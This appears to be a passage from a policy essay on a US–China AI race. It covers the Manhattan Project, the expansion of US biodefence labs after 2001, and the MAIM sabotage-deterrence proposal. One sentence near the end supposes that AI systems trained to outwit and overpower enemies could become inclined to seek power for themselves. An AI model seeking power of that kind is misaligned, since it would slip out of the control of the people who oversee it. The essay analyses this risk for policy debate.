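The *Qiushi* essay could support either view. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up to AGI", and the essay looks like a sign of waking up. But the essay warned about losing control rather than calling for faster development.

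A secret Chinese state project remains possible. It would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely, though smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, much as American ones are, but there is no good public evidence that the state is directing a crash programme to get there first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. As Rendall and colleagues note, it repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China, its supposed rival.

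Racing would be the safer choice if a careless rival was going to race anyway, the rival's victory would be nearly irreversible, and the leader would use its lead for safety. At the end of 2026, it is doubtful that the Chinese state is such a rival. American developers have also used only weeks of their lead for caution, far less than the six months that Aschenbrenner and Amodei described. A Chinese crash programme would strengthen the case for racing, but an American one might provoke it.

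### The German bomb that didn't exist

The Manhattan Project began with a sincere but mistaken fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

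In 1942 German officials decided that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept the research small. The Americans didn't know this. They launched the Manhattan Project the same year, and it eventually employed more than 100,000 people.

In November 1944 an American intelligence team following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards because his reason for joining, the threat of a German bomb, had gone, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

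Starting the Manhattan Project was still reasonable given what the Americans knew in 1942, because even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was worth a great effort to avoid. The clearer failure was continuing the programme after the German threat had disappeared. Soviet spies had meanwhile copied much of the design, so the race against Germany helped to arm the Soviet Union.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The United States was already at war with Germany, and China has a strong AI industry, so any mistake today would be more about China's aims than its abilities. Still, a government that speeds up because of a rival could say in advance what evidence would make it slow down, and keep looking for it. One sign of a race is that a rival stops publishing research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear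 fission and urged Stalin to start work on a bomb. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models and research, that would be much better evidence of a race than a speech about leading the world in AI.

### What happened when America prepared for germ attacks

Preparing for misuse can create a risk of accidents even without a race. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The government responded by paying for many more laboratories to study dangerous germs. According to the Government Accountability Office, the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

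The GAO reported in 2009 that each agency had decided for itself how much laboratory space it needed. Nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed, and nobody was responsible for the total risk. The auditors reasoned that every such laboratory carries some risk that good practice can't remove, so building more raises the overall risk. In 2013 they found that the government still hadn't assessed the national need.

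Some of the accidents were serious. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university failed to report it promptly. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax it believed was dead, to almost 200 laboratories over more than a decade. A GAO audit the following year found 21 cases since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill dangerous germs completely.

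The FBI concluded in 2010 that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who had died before he could stand trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove this. If the FBI was right, a biodefence insider carried out the attack, and the United States responded by giving many more people access to the same kinds of germs.

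The expansion may still have been worthwhile. The laboratories helped to develop treatments and vaccines, and no accident at one of them is known to have started an outbreak among the American public. But the audits show that accidents happened and that nobody could compare the total risk with the benefits. The break-ins during AI companies' hacking tests in 2026 were similar accidents. A government that pays for more of these tests should know who is running them and how well they are contained. The GAO found that this knowledge was missing for the laboratories.

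### Threatening sabotage instead of racing

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an option that involves neither racing nor trusting a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that states should threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give its owner a decisive lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The responses would become more severe if milder ones failed:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
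2. Agents or hackers covertly spoil a training run.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre or its power supply.
4. As a last resort, the military bombs the data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading powers, because data centres are large and fragile. To keep that position stable, they suggest that states make clear which actions would bring which response, and build big data centres far from cities.

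Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is unusual because it uses fear of a rival to slow AI development. If it worked, each country would hold back because it expected to be attacked if it didn't, and researchers would gain time for safety work without a treaty. That is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, take it seriously.

They also doubt that it could last. Better algorithms and chips will let developers do more with smaller, scattered data centres, which are harder to find and destroy. Past sabotage has mostly caused only delays. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before.

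The threat may not be believable either. If companies use AI to fix their own security flaws, hackers might no longer be able to do enough damage, leaving only bombing. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop apparently harmless computing. They think an attack would be more likely once the other side's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed, but by then it might be too late.

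Deterrence also requires both governments to believe that the technology is dangerous enough to justify an attack. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't expect a rival to bomb data centres to prevent it. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that this is less of a problem in Beijing than it was in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states might train their AI systems to outwit and overpower enemies to maintain the threat, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power for themselves.

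Accidents like the break-ins of 2026 would also become more dangerous, because a country expecting sabotage might mistake one for the start of a campaign and retaliate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because they can't tell whether it or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear war. They would consider deterrence mainly if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead was close. That condition seems sensible, but picking the right moment would still take very good intelligence. A country that knew its rival's projects that well could also check whether the rival was keeping to an agreed limit. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and they suggest new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian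 uses. Any such arrangement would need the same kind of knowledge, and using that knowledge to check an agreement is much less likely to start a war than using it to choose targets.
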